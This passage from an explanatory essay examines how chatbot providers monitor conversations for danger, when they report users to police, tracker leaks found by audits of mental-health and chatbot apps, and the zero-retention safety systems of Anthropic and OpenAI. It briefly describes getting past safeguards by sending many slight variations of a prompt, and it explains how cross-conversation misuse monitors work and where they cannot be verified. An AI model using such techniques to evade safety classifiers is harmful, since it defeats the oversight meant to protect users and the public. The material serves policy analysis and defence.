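An arrest after a flag, or a massacre after silence, isn't enough to show whether the decision was right. The analyst's case comes closest to showing that a flag was right, because the woman's phone held evidence that didn't depend on the chats. In the Claude case, most of the public evidence is the chat itself. To judge the Tumbler Ridge decision fairly, an evaluator would need to know how many other accounts OpenAI banned over violent content without telling the police, and how many of those users never hurt anyone. OpenAI hasn't published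 either number.

### Half a conversation

The *Palm Beach Post*, which Berrien quotes, reported that the logs deputies received in the analyst's case contained only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that the evidence against his client also leaves out the replies. Providers justify monitoring more context by saying that words are easy to misread without it, yet in these cases the police got less of the conversation than the monitor did.

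The chatbot's missing replies could change the meaning of the user's messages. Suppose Robin had asked the chatbot to help write a thriller, and it had replied, "Your character needs to know when the school is empty." Robin's next message, the question about Fridays, would look like planning to an officer who saw only Robin's side. The replies could also hurt the user's case or embarrass the company by showing that ChatGPT had encouraged a plan. A deputy who read the analyst's messages said they showed rehearsal and planning. The replies might not have changed that judgment, but the accused person needs them to test it.

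Sending the AI's replies along with the user's messages would reveal more of the conversation, which seems to conflict with data minimization. But the GDPR also requires data to be adequate for its purpose, and the user's messages alone are a poor basis for an arrest. A provider could send fewer days of chat but include both sides of each exchange.

### What therapists have to disclose

Therapists have faced this choice for half a century. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he planned to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later the student killed her. Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person,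 even if doing so means breaking confidentiality.

Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account of the analyst's case, describes the same conflict between confidentiality and warning in OpenAI's reports. The comparison with therapists helps define the threshold. Under California's current statute, a therapist's duty arises when a patient makes a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, and the therapist can satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. The analyst's messages would easily have triggered that duty.

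OpenAI's rule is broader because the user doesn't have to name a target, but narrower because the danger must be imminent. It also doesn't mention warning the victim. Leaving that decision to the police is defensible, because a provider may not know who the victim is or how to reach them, and a mistaken warning could terrify someone needlessly. But the victim's protection then depends on how the police respond, and in the original case, a report to the police didn't save Tarasoff.

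A therapist has also met the patient and can ask follow-up questions and arrange treatment, while a reviewer at OpenAI has only a transcript. This is an argument for a stricter reporting threshold at the company, though someone who favors more reporting could answer that a reviewer who can't investigate should pass the case to someone who can.

The court's critics feared that patients would stop confiding and that more people would die as a result. In his dissent, Justice William Clark warned that the duty would discourage people from seeking treatment. A 2014 paper by the economist Griffin Edwards provides some evidence for these fears. He compared US states before and after they adopted such laws, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may say less, or therapists may avoid patients who seem violent. But other differences between the states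 could explain some of the result, and homicide rates can't show how patients or therapists behaved. Nobody has measured whether police referrals from chatbots also lead to more killings.

### Facebook and school software

In 2017, Facebook began using software to scan posts for suicide risk. It sent worrying posts to trained reviewers, who could call the local police. In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the system had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. Facebook didn't publish how those visits ended, so the number doesn't show how many lives the system saved or how many of those people weren't at risk. *The New York Times* found a case in which a police officer told a woman she had to go to a hospital for an assessment, even though she denied being suicidal.

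Better figures are available from American schools, many of which pay companies to scan what students write on school accounts and devices. The Associated Press used a public records request to obtain data on more than 1,200 incidents that one such product, Gaggle, flagged over ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework. Precision was therefore only about a third, even though Gaggle employs people to screen alerts before they reach a school. Recall is unknown, because nobody counted the students in danger whom Gaggle missed.

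A precision of one in three might be quite good for a counselor who can talk to a student quietly, but it is terrible for the police. The Associated Press also described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans while classmates were teasing her about her tan. Her school's Gaggle software flagged it, and the police arrested her within hours. She was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school hadn't used the product as intended and should have treated the joke as a teachable moment.

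Even a correct alert can have harsh consequences. School officials in Polk County, Florida, reported nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations. The alerts may have saved some of those students' lives and led others to stop writing about their feelings, but the figures don't show how many students were affected in each way.

Monitoring is easier to defend in schools than in chatbots because schools are legally responsible for the children, know who each student is, and have a counselor on site. A chatbot provider has none of these advantages. It may have to give the police an account name and an email address, and its user may live in a country where a police visit is more dangerous than the threat that prompted it.

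### What the laws require

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots, roughly AI systems that can meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation. Operators must have and publish a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. For users they know are minors, operators must also show a break reminder every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit material.

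From July 1, 2027, operators must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report giving the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous year and describing how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The report can't include personal information about users. The law doesn't require operators to notify a parent, a friend or the police. It also doesn't mention reading earlier conversations, so an operator could comply with a monitor that reads only the current chat.

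The law still encourages more monitoring, because an operator can't refer suicidal users without detecting them. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A missed case could therefore cost the company more than an unnecessary crisis message, which costs almost nothing. The required count won't correct this imbalance, because a company could report a high total by showing a hotline number to users who don't need it.

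New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In October 2025, US senators proposed the stricter GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. The age checks would make companies collect more information about adults too.

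Laws that require reports to the authorities are mostly older and narrower. US providers don't have to search for child sexual abuse material, but they must report any they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which sends the reports on to the police. OpenAI says these reports may identify the user and the child and include the material itself. It made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, although one user can be the subject of several.

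For threats of violence, the US Stored Communications Act allows but doesn't require a provider to hand over messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Huxiu points out that this leaves companies to set their own standards. The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter and requires a hosting service to promptly inform the police if it comes to suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, though the Act rules out any general duty to monitor users. It is not settled how far this applies to private conversations with a chatbot.

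A duty to report what a company already knows can discourage it from looking. A duty to detect encourages it to look, but if the two were combined, every improvement in the monitor would lead to more police reports. Legislators who want companies to find suicidal users can avoid this by keeping the duties separate, as California did.

### How readily a provider should report

Suppose p is the probability that a flagged person is really dangerous, B is the benefit of telling a recipient if they are, and C is the harm of telling that recipient if they aren't. Telling them does more good than harm on average if:

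p > C / (B + C)

A mistaken crisis line message does so little harm (C) that almost any probability (p) justifies sending one. For a report to the police, suppose stopping an attack does 20 times as much good as a mistaken visit does harm. The report would then be justified at any probability above 1/21, or about 5%.

That is the best argument for reporting widely, and it is a strong one. Police may be able to apologize for a mistaken visit, but they can't undo a murder. The company may be the only one that has seen the plan, as OpenAI may have been in the analyst's case, because his victim stayed silent. Police can also add information a company can't see, such as a history of violence, a registered gun or an earlier call from a frightened relative. A company that waits until its own evidence is conclusive may miss the chance to combine it with police information while both are weak on their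 own but strong together. A reporting rule needn't lead to arrests, since officers could start by talking to the person.

But the 5% figure holds only if a report always prevents the attack. If only one report in ten does, B falls from 20 to 2, and a report is justified only when the probability of an attack exceeds one third. The police had a warning about Tarasoff's killer and let him go. Each report also takes time away from others, so many weak reports make officers less likely to act on a serious one.

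People who want narrow reporting can add that C is larger than it looks. Police visits to people in crisis sometimes end in forced hospitalization or a shooting. Mistaken reports will fall more often on some groups, such as people who write in dialect or joke about violence. Some governments will want protests reported as dangers. Many people also write down violent fantasies to get rid of the thought, which is different from threatening someone. If they learn that their writing may be reported to the police, they will stop writing and keep the thought, and the monitor will no longer be able to detect the few who meant it. The formula leaves out this last harm because it falls on people whom nobody flagged.

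On balance, different recipients call for different rules. A provider can reasonably set a low threshold for the chatbot to respond and a higher one for alerting a contact the user chose. The analyst's case is a sensible model for alerting the police. It involved an identifiable victim, a stated plan and actions outside the chat that the police could check. A rule that strict might still have missed the killer in Tumbler Ridge. Families there could fairly reply that they would have preferred a hundred mistaken police visits, and a provider that chooses the stricter rule should tell them how many such visits it avoids.

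## Checking where conversation data goes: what audits of mental-health apps show

A provider that shows flagged conversations only to its own reviewers can still send parts of ordinary conversations to outsiders. Chatbot websites and apps often contain code from other companies that counts visitors, reports crashes or helps sell advertising, and this code can pick up what a user types. Users can't see this happen, and a privacy policy is only the company's promise. Researchers have checked such promises for years in mental-health apps, where people confide much the same things as Robin does, and in 2026 they started checking general chatbots.

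### How an audit works

*What's on Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) audited 25 Android apps for therapy and life coaching. The researchers first used language models to list the kinds of data each developer disclosed collecting in its privacy policy and the recipients it named. Two of the researchers checked the results by labeling the policies themselves.

The researchers then searched each app's code for trackers, ready-made components that report a user's activity to another company. A tracker in the code shows only that an app could send data, so they also ran the apps on a real phone. They signed up under a fake identity, chatted, filled in mood diaries, and recorded the traffic between the phone and the internet.

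Apps encrypt this traffic. To read it, an auditor routes it through a computer set up to look like the app's server, but many apps reject the connection. Georgiou and colleagues could fully use only 20 of the 25 apps, because the other five required an access code from an employer or clinic. They decrypted the traffic of eight of those 20. For the other 12, they could see which companies the app contacted but not what it sent.

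To trace conversations, the auditors typed a phrase that would never occur by chance, "PURPLE-CANARY-1234", and searched the traffic for it. In the five chat apps where they could both enter the phrase and decrypt the traffic, they found it being sent to the app's own servers. Monitoring a phone's traffic cannot show whether the server then forwards the message to an AI company or an advertiser, because that transfer does not pass through the phone.

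The last step is to compare the recipients in the traffic with those in the policy.

### What auditors found in mental-health apps

Huckvale, Torous and Larsen set the early benchmark in *Assessment of the Data Sharing and Privacy Practices of Smartphone Apps* (2019). In January 2018 they collected the 36 top-ranked apps in searches for depression and quitting smoking in the US and Australian app stores. Thirty-three sent data to third parties. Nine of those had no privacy policy, five had a policy that didn't mention the sharing, and three had a policy that ruled it out.

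Only two apps sent health information that users had entered, in one case from a health diary and in the other about substance use. But 24 sent an advertising identifier, a code that lets a company recognize the same phone in different apps. Combined with the app's name, this code can suggest that the phone's owner is depressed, even if no outsider sees the diary. Huckvale and colleagues didn't test whether advertisers used it that way.

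*On the Privacy of Mental Health Apps* (Iwaya, Babar and colleagues, 2022) examined 27 popular apps and found four that could leak personal data to third parties. Twenty-four of the 27 privacy policies required at least a college education to understand. The researchers also asked every developer for its data protection impact assessment. Three replied that they had done one, and two of those had published it. The others may have done assessments without disclosing them, but a user would have been able to learn no more than the researchers did.

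AI health chatbots show much the same pattern. Wairimu and Iwaya (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots*, found trackers in the code of 15 out of 16 health chatbots. One contained 15 trackers, though its developer had disclosed only a payment service and Google Play. Another developer had disclosed Google Analytics, which the researchers couldn't find in the app. Because the policies erred in both directions, the errors look more like carelessness than an attempt to hide trackers.

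Georgiou and colleagues found 127 trackers across 25 apps, but the apps' privacy policies listed only 19. All but one app had at least one unlisted tracker. Talkie, an AI companion with more than ten million downloads, had 21 trackers, and its policy listed none of them. Wysa, Youper, Happify and Aura assured new users that what they shared was private or confidential, but contained trackers their policies didn't list.

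Georgiou and colleagues counted a tracker as undisclosed unless the policy named it. This standard is stricter than the GDPR's, which also allows companies to list categories of recipients. Huckvale and colleagues gave developers credit for disclosing the sharing in general terms, so we can't tell from the two audits whether apps have become less honest since 2018. When Georgiou and colleagues ran the 20 apps, 42% of the tracking services they saw in use were for advertising or for measuring which ads bring in customers. The rest had other purposes, such as reporting crashes.

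Rocky, a coaching app, sent the text of every coaching message from the user's phone to Amazon, which turned it into speech. Rocky's policy mentioned neither Amazon nor speech synthesis. Although the messages came from the coach rather than the user, a reply like "It makes sense that you dread seeing your father" reveals a good deal about the user.

Some developers seem not to have known what their own apps contained. Limbic told the researchers that its app declared a need for the microphone only because another company's customer-support tool had added the declaration, and promised to remove it. Hapday rewrote its policy within days of hearing from them and named its analytics and AI providers. *The Quality and Characteristics of Digital Mental Health Apps*, a review of 436 apps, found that about half collected location data and more than a quarter collected a full address or postcode.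 The shares were similar among apps unrelated to mental health, which suggests that developers build therapy apps much as they build any other app.

### BetterHelp and Cerebral

In two US cases, regulators concluded that a company had broken its promises for profit. BetterHelp, which matches people with counselors online, asked about depression, suicidal thoughts and medication in its sign-up questionnaire and repeatedly promised to keep the answers private. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, alleged that BetterHelp had given email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. According to the complaint, BetterHelp also told Facebook which customers had been in therapy before, so that Facebook could show BetterHelp's ads to similar people, and this helped bring in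 tens of thousands of paying customers.

Healthcare Dive reported that the alleged sharing ran from 2013 through 2020 and that BetterHelp settled without admitting wrongdoing. Under the FTC's final order, the company paid $7.8 million for partial refunds and may no longer share health data for advertising. It also had to tell the recipients to delete the data it had sent them. But the complaint alleges that BetterHelp had never limited how recipients could use the data, and that Facebook and others had already used it for their own research and to improve advertising, which deleting it would not undo.

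Cerebral, which offers psychiatric care online, agreed to a similar order in April 2024. The FTC alleged that tracking tools on its website and apps had passed information about nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. The data included names, birth dates and prescription histories. Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million and to stop using health information for most advertising. The case also covered promotional postcards that the company had mailed without envelopes to over 6,000 patients, with wording that appeared to reveal their diagnosis.

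### Why US health privacy law often doesn't apply

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies only to health insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims, health care providers that handle transactions such as insurance billing electronically, and the contractors who work with patient data for any of them. *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots* notes that most Americans surveyed wrongly believe HIPAA covers the data in their health apps.

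If Robin tells a psychologist at a clinic about the bullying, HIPAA limits what the clinic may do with the information. HIPAA generally doesn't apply when Robin types the same words into ChatGPT, because OpenAI isn't Robin's health care provider or insurer. The same is true of most therapy apps. HIPAA may cover an app that a clinic provides to its patients, so two people can use similar chatbots with very different protection and not know it.

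Outside HIPAA, the main federal safeguard is the ban on deceptive promises that the FTC enforced against BetterHelp. Enforcement usually comes after the harm is done, and the ban is harder to apply to a company that promises little. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since 2024, requires consent to collect or share health data beyond what a service needs. It also covers health information that a company infers from other data, which plausibly includes a suicide risk score. European regulators can act on poor disclosure alone. In April 2025, the Italian data protection authority fined the developer of Replika, an AI companion, €5 million, partly for inadequate privacy notices.

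Weak rules matter more because there is a market for the data. Georgiou and colleagues cite a 2023 investigation that found 11 data brokers willing to sell information about Americans' mental health, in bulk for as little as six cents a record. They suspect that app trackers supply the same market, but nobody in these audits traced a record from an app to a broker.

### Crisis Text Line

The case closest to safety monitoring involved no advertising. Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose counselors answer text messages from people in distress, many of them suicidal. It removed identifying details from conversations and shared the resulting data with Loris.ai, a customer-service software company that it partly owned. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* (2022), Loris used the data to develop AI that helps service agents understand sentiment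 in customers' messages.

Politico reported Crisis Text Line's data-sharing arrangement with Loris in January 2022, and the helpline ended it within days. Crisis Text Line defended the arrangement, saying that it had thoroughly scrubbed the data, that Loris could access the data only in a secure environment the helpline controlled, and that any revenue would have paid for more counseling. Trujillo (2025), a reply on behalf of Crisis Text Line, states that the organization had been open about the aims of the relationship, never gained financially from it, and required Loris to return or delete the data.

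Texters had also seen a consent document, but Silicon Republic reported concerns that they hadn't understood what they were agreeing to. Someone who texts a helpline because they want to die can't be expected to weigh a data-sharing clause. Silicon Republic added that researchers have sometimes traced anonymized records back to individuals.

EPIC, an American privacy group, had supported the helpline's work on sharing scrubbed data with academic researchers, but it objected to the commercial use however well the messages were scrubbed. Contextual integrity explains how someone can hold both views. Removing names makes the information less sensitive, but people still wrote to a counselor for help, and a software company still used their words to build a product for call centers. danah boyd, a founding board member who had voted on these questions, wrote in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*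 that the board had concluded it was wrong to share the data.

A traffic audit would have missed all of this, because the texts went from the sender's phone to the helpline, as the sender expected, and Loris got access later.

### Trackers on chatbot pages

Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (*Tracking Conversations*, 2026) opened accounts with 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each, and searched the traffic for those words and for the account's name and email address. Seventeen chatbots shared some information with at least one third party. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets a website's owner replay what a visitor saw and did. All three named some recipients in their privacy policies but left out Clarity.

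Fifteen chatbots sent third parties the conversation's web address or identification number. This lets the recipient link events from the same chat, but it doesn't reveal what the user wrote unless outsiders can open the address. In the private modes that some chatbots offer, the researchers saw no conversation content or user identity go to any third party. Providers mostly advertise these modes as a way to keep chats out of the user's history and training, so users worried about trackers may not know that the modes help with those too.

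In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chatbots in May 2026 and worked out how the leaks happen. Many chatbots give each conversation a short title that summarizes the user's question, and put it in the web page's title. Tracking tools have always read page titles, but while a shoe store's page title is "Men's Running Shoes", a chatbot's might be "Avoiding bullies at school". The chatbot often creates the title only after its first answer, so some trackers miss it at first and collect it when the user returns to the conversation. That happened on all nine sites where the researchers traced the mechanism in detail. On one of them, Writesonic, deleting a conversation sent its title to Google Analytics.

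| What the chatbot sent to trackers | General chatbots (25) | Education, health and legal chatbots (17) |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation's title | 13 | 8 |
| The user's exact words | 4 | 5 |
| The title and, to any tracker, the user's email address | 11 | 8 |
| The title and email address, both to the same company | 8 | 7 |

The last row is the most serious because the recipient may be able to link the conversation to a named person. Some sites sent a hash of the email address, which is a scrambled code computed from it. Hashing protects less than it seems to, because the same address always produces the same code, so any company that already has the address can compute the code and look for a match.

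The health chatbots contacted trackers less than the education and legal chatbots did. Only one of them, the companion mode of a service called iAsk, leaked conversations, but it also sent the user's email address unhashed.

Bekos and colleagues accepted every cookie request, connected from the eastern United States, and tested only websites, so someone who refuses cookies or uses a phone app may be less exposed, or exposed to different companies. The results also go out of date quickly. ChatGPT had been sending conversation titles to Meta and users' email addresses, or hashes of them, to Google, but it removed those trackers before the study was finished, as did Grok. TheLawGPT fixed its leak after the researchers reported it. These changes suggest that providers can stop this sharing once someone notices it.

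An outside test can also miss data that a company shares through its own servers. Jazlan and colleagues saw ChatGPT send data to its own web address in a format that included fields from Datadog and Statsig, two outside analytics services. Someone watching the browser could not tell whether OpenAI passed the data on. Gemini and Meta AI contacted no third parties in that study, but their owners run two of the world's largest advertising businesses.

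### Recipients inside the provider's walls

Outsiders depend largely on what companies publish to learn what happens to data after it reaches its first recipient. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies, help pages and on-screen notices of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as they stood in February 2026. All five providers make some promise not to sell users' data. Christakis considers these promises genuine, in the sense that the providers don't hand over conversations for other companies to exploit independently. But they do share data with vendors who work for them, sometimes for safety audits, and users usually can't find out which vendors see their conversations or under what safeguards.

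Christakis recommends that providers publish which vendors and internal teams can read full conversations and which get only redacted or derived data. That would help an evaluator more than any promise not to sell data, because a provider can keep that promise and still let a safety vendor read Robin's chats. The recommendation to give users separate controls for safety, analytics and training would also help, because a user who accepts monitoring for suicide risk hasn't agreed to analytics or training.

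The study also found that providers may keep human-reviewed chats for up to three years after the user deletes them, and safety scores for up to seven years. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for some American adults, with personalization on by default. If memory is also on, the system uses past chats to choose the ads. The history that lets a monitor detect that Robin has been miserable for weeks could also reveal this to an advertiser, and only the provider's internal rules separate the two uses. Christakis examined public documents, not the systems themselves, so the study can't show how well those rules work.

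Improving the product is another such use. In OpenAI's Project Lily, contractors rated ChatGPT conversations. Unlike the reviewers who check safety flags, they could open a chat that showed no sign of danger. The user had wanted an answer and had probably received one long before a contractor read the chat.

A company can also fail or be sold, and its users' conversations may then pass to a buyer along with its other assets. Some users of an AI companion might welcome this because they could keep a character they are attached to and the history that makes it familiar. Others might not want a company they never chose to hold what they confided.

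Under US bankruptcy law, a company can sell personal data fairly easily if its privacy policy allowed the transfer. If the policy forbade it, the court has to appoint a privacy ombudsman and specifically approve the sale. Huckvale and colleagues read 25 policies in 2018 and found only three that covered what would happen to users' data if someone took over the company or it closed. A provider that keeps suicide risk scores for seven years should be able to explain what would happen to the scores as well as the chats.

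### Auditing a safety monitor

None of these audits found a company selling risk scores or using them to target ads. But the auditors weren't looking for scores, and a monitor that runs on the provider's servers creates them where phone and browser tests can't detect them. The lack of such findings is therefore weak evidence that safety data stays with the provider. Nor are the 127 trackers found in therapy apps evidence that this data leaks.

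One lesson still applies to safety monitoring, which is that a broken privacy promise can go unnoticed for years. BetterHelp's alleged sharing lasted about seven years, under a policy that customers had no reason to doubt. An evaluator shouldn't accept a provider's statement that it uses safety data only for safety unless there is some way to check it.

An outside evaluator can do part of that check. Microsoft Clarity can record the text visible on a page, so if a chatbot with Clarity installed shows Robin a crisis message, the recording may include it. Anyone who saw the message there would learn that the monitor had judged Robin to be at risk. None of these studies tested for this, but an evaluator could do so by writing something from a test account that triggers the message, then searching the traffic for its wording.

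Users in Europe can also ask a company who received their data. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that they can generally demand the recipients' names, not just categories such as "service providers". The answer is only as complete as the company's own records, but giving a false one would itself break the law.

Checking the remaining data flows requires access to the provider's internal systems. The auditor could put one canary phrase in an ordinary test conversation and another in a conversation written to trigger a flag, then search for both in the provider's training data, advertising systems and vendor accounts a few weeks later. Finding the second phrase in an advertising database would show that text from that conversation had reached it. Not finding the phrase wouldn't rule out sharing, because the monitor also passes on risk scores and one-line safety notes that a model generates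 from the conversation. These don't contain the phrase, so the auditor has to trace them by the attached account number.

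## Storing and reviewing conversations so that fewer people can read them

If a provider deletes each message right after answering it, nobody can later steal the message, demand it in court or find a new use for it. But a monitor then can't connect Robin's question about Fridays with the chat ten days earlier about how a school attacker got inside. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both looked for ways to keep business customers' conversations long enough to compare them without letting their own staff read them.

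Zero data retention is a provider's promise to delete conversations immediately. Providers offer it mainly to businesses that reach a model through an API, the link by which one company's software calls another's. An API request usually includes the conversation so far, because the model retains nothing from earlier requests. A classifier can therefore still read the current conversation before the provider deletes it, but not earlier conversations. Under these agreements, Anthropic still stores the results of its safety classifiers and may store the text itself to comply with the law or combat misuse.

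A monitor that works across conversations has to carry something from one to the next. If s is the stored record and m is a new message, each message updates the record:

sₜ = g(sₜ₋₁, mₜ)

The record can be the full text of every message, a short note, or a running score. A smaller record reveals less, but the monitor can't recover what it discarded. If it had kept only a low score for Robin's chat about the attacker, it couldn't determine why that chat matters to the question about Fridays. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says a system can't detect behavior over time unless it retains some information from earlier.

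### From a 30-day rule to customer-held storage

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Customers with zero retention agreements had to give up that protection to use these models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Someone may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards, and a spying or extortion campaign may consist of tasks that each look routine.

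Under this rule, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the rule, calls 30 days a minimum. By November the list also included versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models.

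Many businesses accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models, because storing text with Anthropic meant notifying their own customers, changing contracts and meeting internal rules about sensitive data. Anthropic had expected the storage requirement to be unpopular and wrote in an August risk report that it might hurt the company's business, especially if competitors didn't adopt one too, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

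OpenAI didn't follow, and on August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which it designed to find patterns across conversations while keeping zero data retention. The *Wall Street Journal* saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Early testers reportedly included Microsoft and Databricks.

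Less than two weeks later, on September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets customers hold the stored text themselves. Anthropic had developed it with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Until the system was ready, eligible customers got zero retention on the Fable models, while real-time classifiers continued to check their traffic.

Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, reports that Anthropic opened the system to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23. It works on Anthropic's platform and through Amazon and Google, with support for Microsoft's Foundry still to come. OpenAI had planned to start its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. TMTPost's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* reports that by late November, OpenAI's product page listed zero retention with Private Safety Processing as one of two parts of a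 business package called Private Intelligence. The listing shows that OpenAI was advertising the product, but it doesn't show how many customers use it.

### How the two business systems work

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of what the company wants to detect. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or which security tools can detect it. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may point to an attack. Suppose both come from an employee's account at a bank.

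With Private Safety Processing, the text of both conversations stays on infrastructure the bank controls. An automated system analyzes them together. If it finds a risk, the bank receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI uses these to decide whether to act against the account, for instance by restricting it. Its staff don't see the text unless the bank chooses to share it in an appeal or an investigation. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also describes a version in development that would store the text on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that the bank controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.

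With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the text goes to the bank's own cloud storage, under the bank's encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this text for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. When they find something, they create an alert called a Safety Case. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), the alert contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team collects the alert, looks up the transcripts in its own storage and reports back to Anthropic. If the bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google, the cloud company runs the checks and the data stays in that company's environment.

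Customers have to switch on these protections. They can choose separate storage, their own keys and fully automated review separately, so a bank could use its own storage and still allow Anthropic's reviewers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the system is free but cloud companies charge for storing and moving the data.

The keys give only partial protection. A classifier can't judge encrypted text the way it judges ordinary text, so some program has to decrypt it, and the bank has to let that program use its key. Encryption keeps a curious employee at the provider, or a thief who copies the storage, from reading the conversations, but the program can still read everything. OpenAI's August post doesn't explain what prevents staff from changing the program so that it passes on more than the category and severity, which is the sort of question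 a technical white paper should answer. Gogia thinks the design is feasible and that the hard part is verifying it.

Limiting how much text leaves the system does not limit how sensitive the result can be. If the signal had eight categories and four levels of severity, it could carry at most log₂(8 × 4) = 5 bits, less than a computer normally uses to store one letter. But five bits are enough to encode "suicide risk, severe", which may be the most sensitive thing anyone could learn about Robin.

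Both systems also change who reads flagged conversations. Many companies told Anthropic that flags should go to their own staff, who are already cleared to see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. An employee may see this differently. If a teacher confides in a chatbot on a school account, a reviewer at OpenAI would be a stranger, while the school's security team works for the teacher's employer. Neither company describes its system as a way to monitor employees for suicide risk, and using it for that would need a separate justification, however few outsiders could read the conversations.

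Sending flags to the customer also works badly if the customer is misusing the model, because the alert goes to the people it is about. OpenAI keeps some protection against this because it receives its own signal and can act on it. Anthropic relies more on the customer's report, although it limits the system to eligible organizations. When credentials are stolen, the customer is a natural recipient because it is the victim. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary when viewed one at a time, and that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves.

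Anthropic acknowledges that human review of flags helps confirm real misuse and clear false positives. If the provider's reviewers can't look, someone at the customer must, and a small firm may have nobody with the time or training. OpenAI could then restrict an account over a harmless conversation that no human has read. The firm can appeal by handing over the text, so it may have to give up some privacy to correct the provider's mistake, as an adult does by uploading a passport to leave ChatGPT's teen mode.

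### The exception for suspected child abuse images

OpenAI makes one exception to zero retention. To meet its legal duty to report child sexual abuse material, it keeps images that its systems flag as possible abuse, and its staff review them before reporting. This applies to every zero retention customer, and the new system doesn't change it. The footnote that sets out the exception limits it to images, so it doesn't cover worrying text.

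There are good reasons to treat child sexual abuse images differently. Possessing them is a crime, and software can match known ones against a list of digital fingerprints without interpreting anyone's intentions. It can't identify new images this way. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and Google closed his account and reported him. *The New York Times* found that the police had cleared him but that Google still refused to restore the account. A human check before a report is therefore worth having, even though a stranger may see a family's medical photograph.

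### Other designs and their costs

Providers could combine these systems with other designs or replace them. Each design protects a user's words from only some of the people who might gain access to them.

| Design | Provider's staff | Thieves | Courts | Later reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short retention | No protection until deletion | Less to steal | Less to demand, unless a judge orders the provider to keep it | Possible only until deletion |
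| Expiring notes | Staff may be able to read the notes | Less text, but all of it sensitive | The same notes | Narrower than with full chats |
| Classifier on the user's device | Strong for whatever stays on the device | Depends on the device's security | Police may seize the device | Strong for whatever stays on the device |
| Secure hardware | Strong if hardware and software work as intended | Strong, except against some physical attacks | Strong if the provider keeps no text or keys | Depends on later software versions |
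| Summaries of many conversations | Strong for staff who see only the summaries | None for the stored chats | None for the stored chats | None for the stored chats |

Under all of these designs, the monitor still draws inferences from the conversation, whether it runs on a phone or in a sealed server. A wrong flag can still cause harm if somebody acts on it.

**Short retention** is the simplest to understand and check. Suppose the gap between two related conversations averages ten days, and that short gaps are more common than long ones in the usual exponential pattern. A monitor that stores text for W days then has both conversations in this share of cases:

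1 − e^(−W/10)

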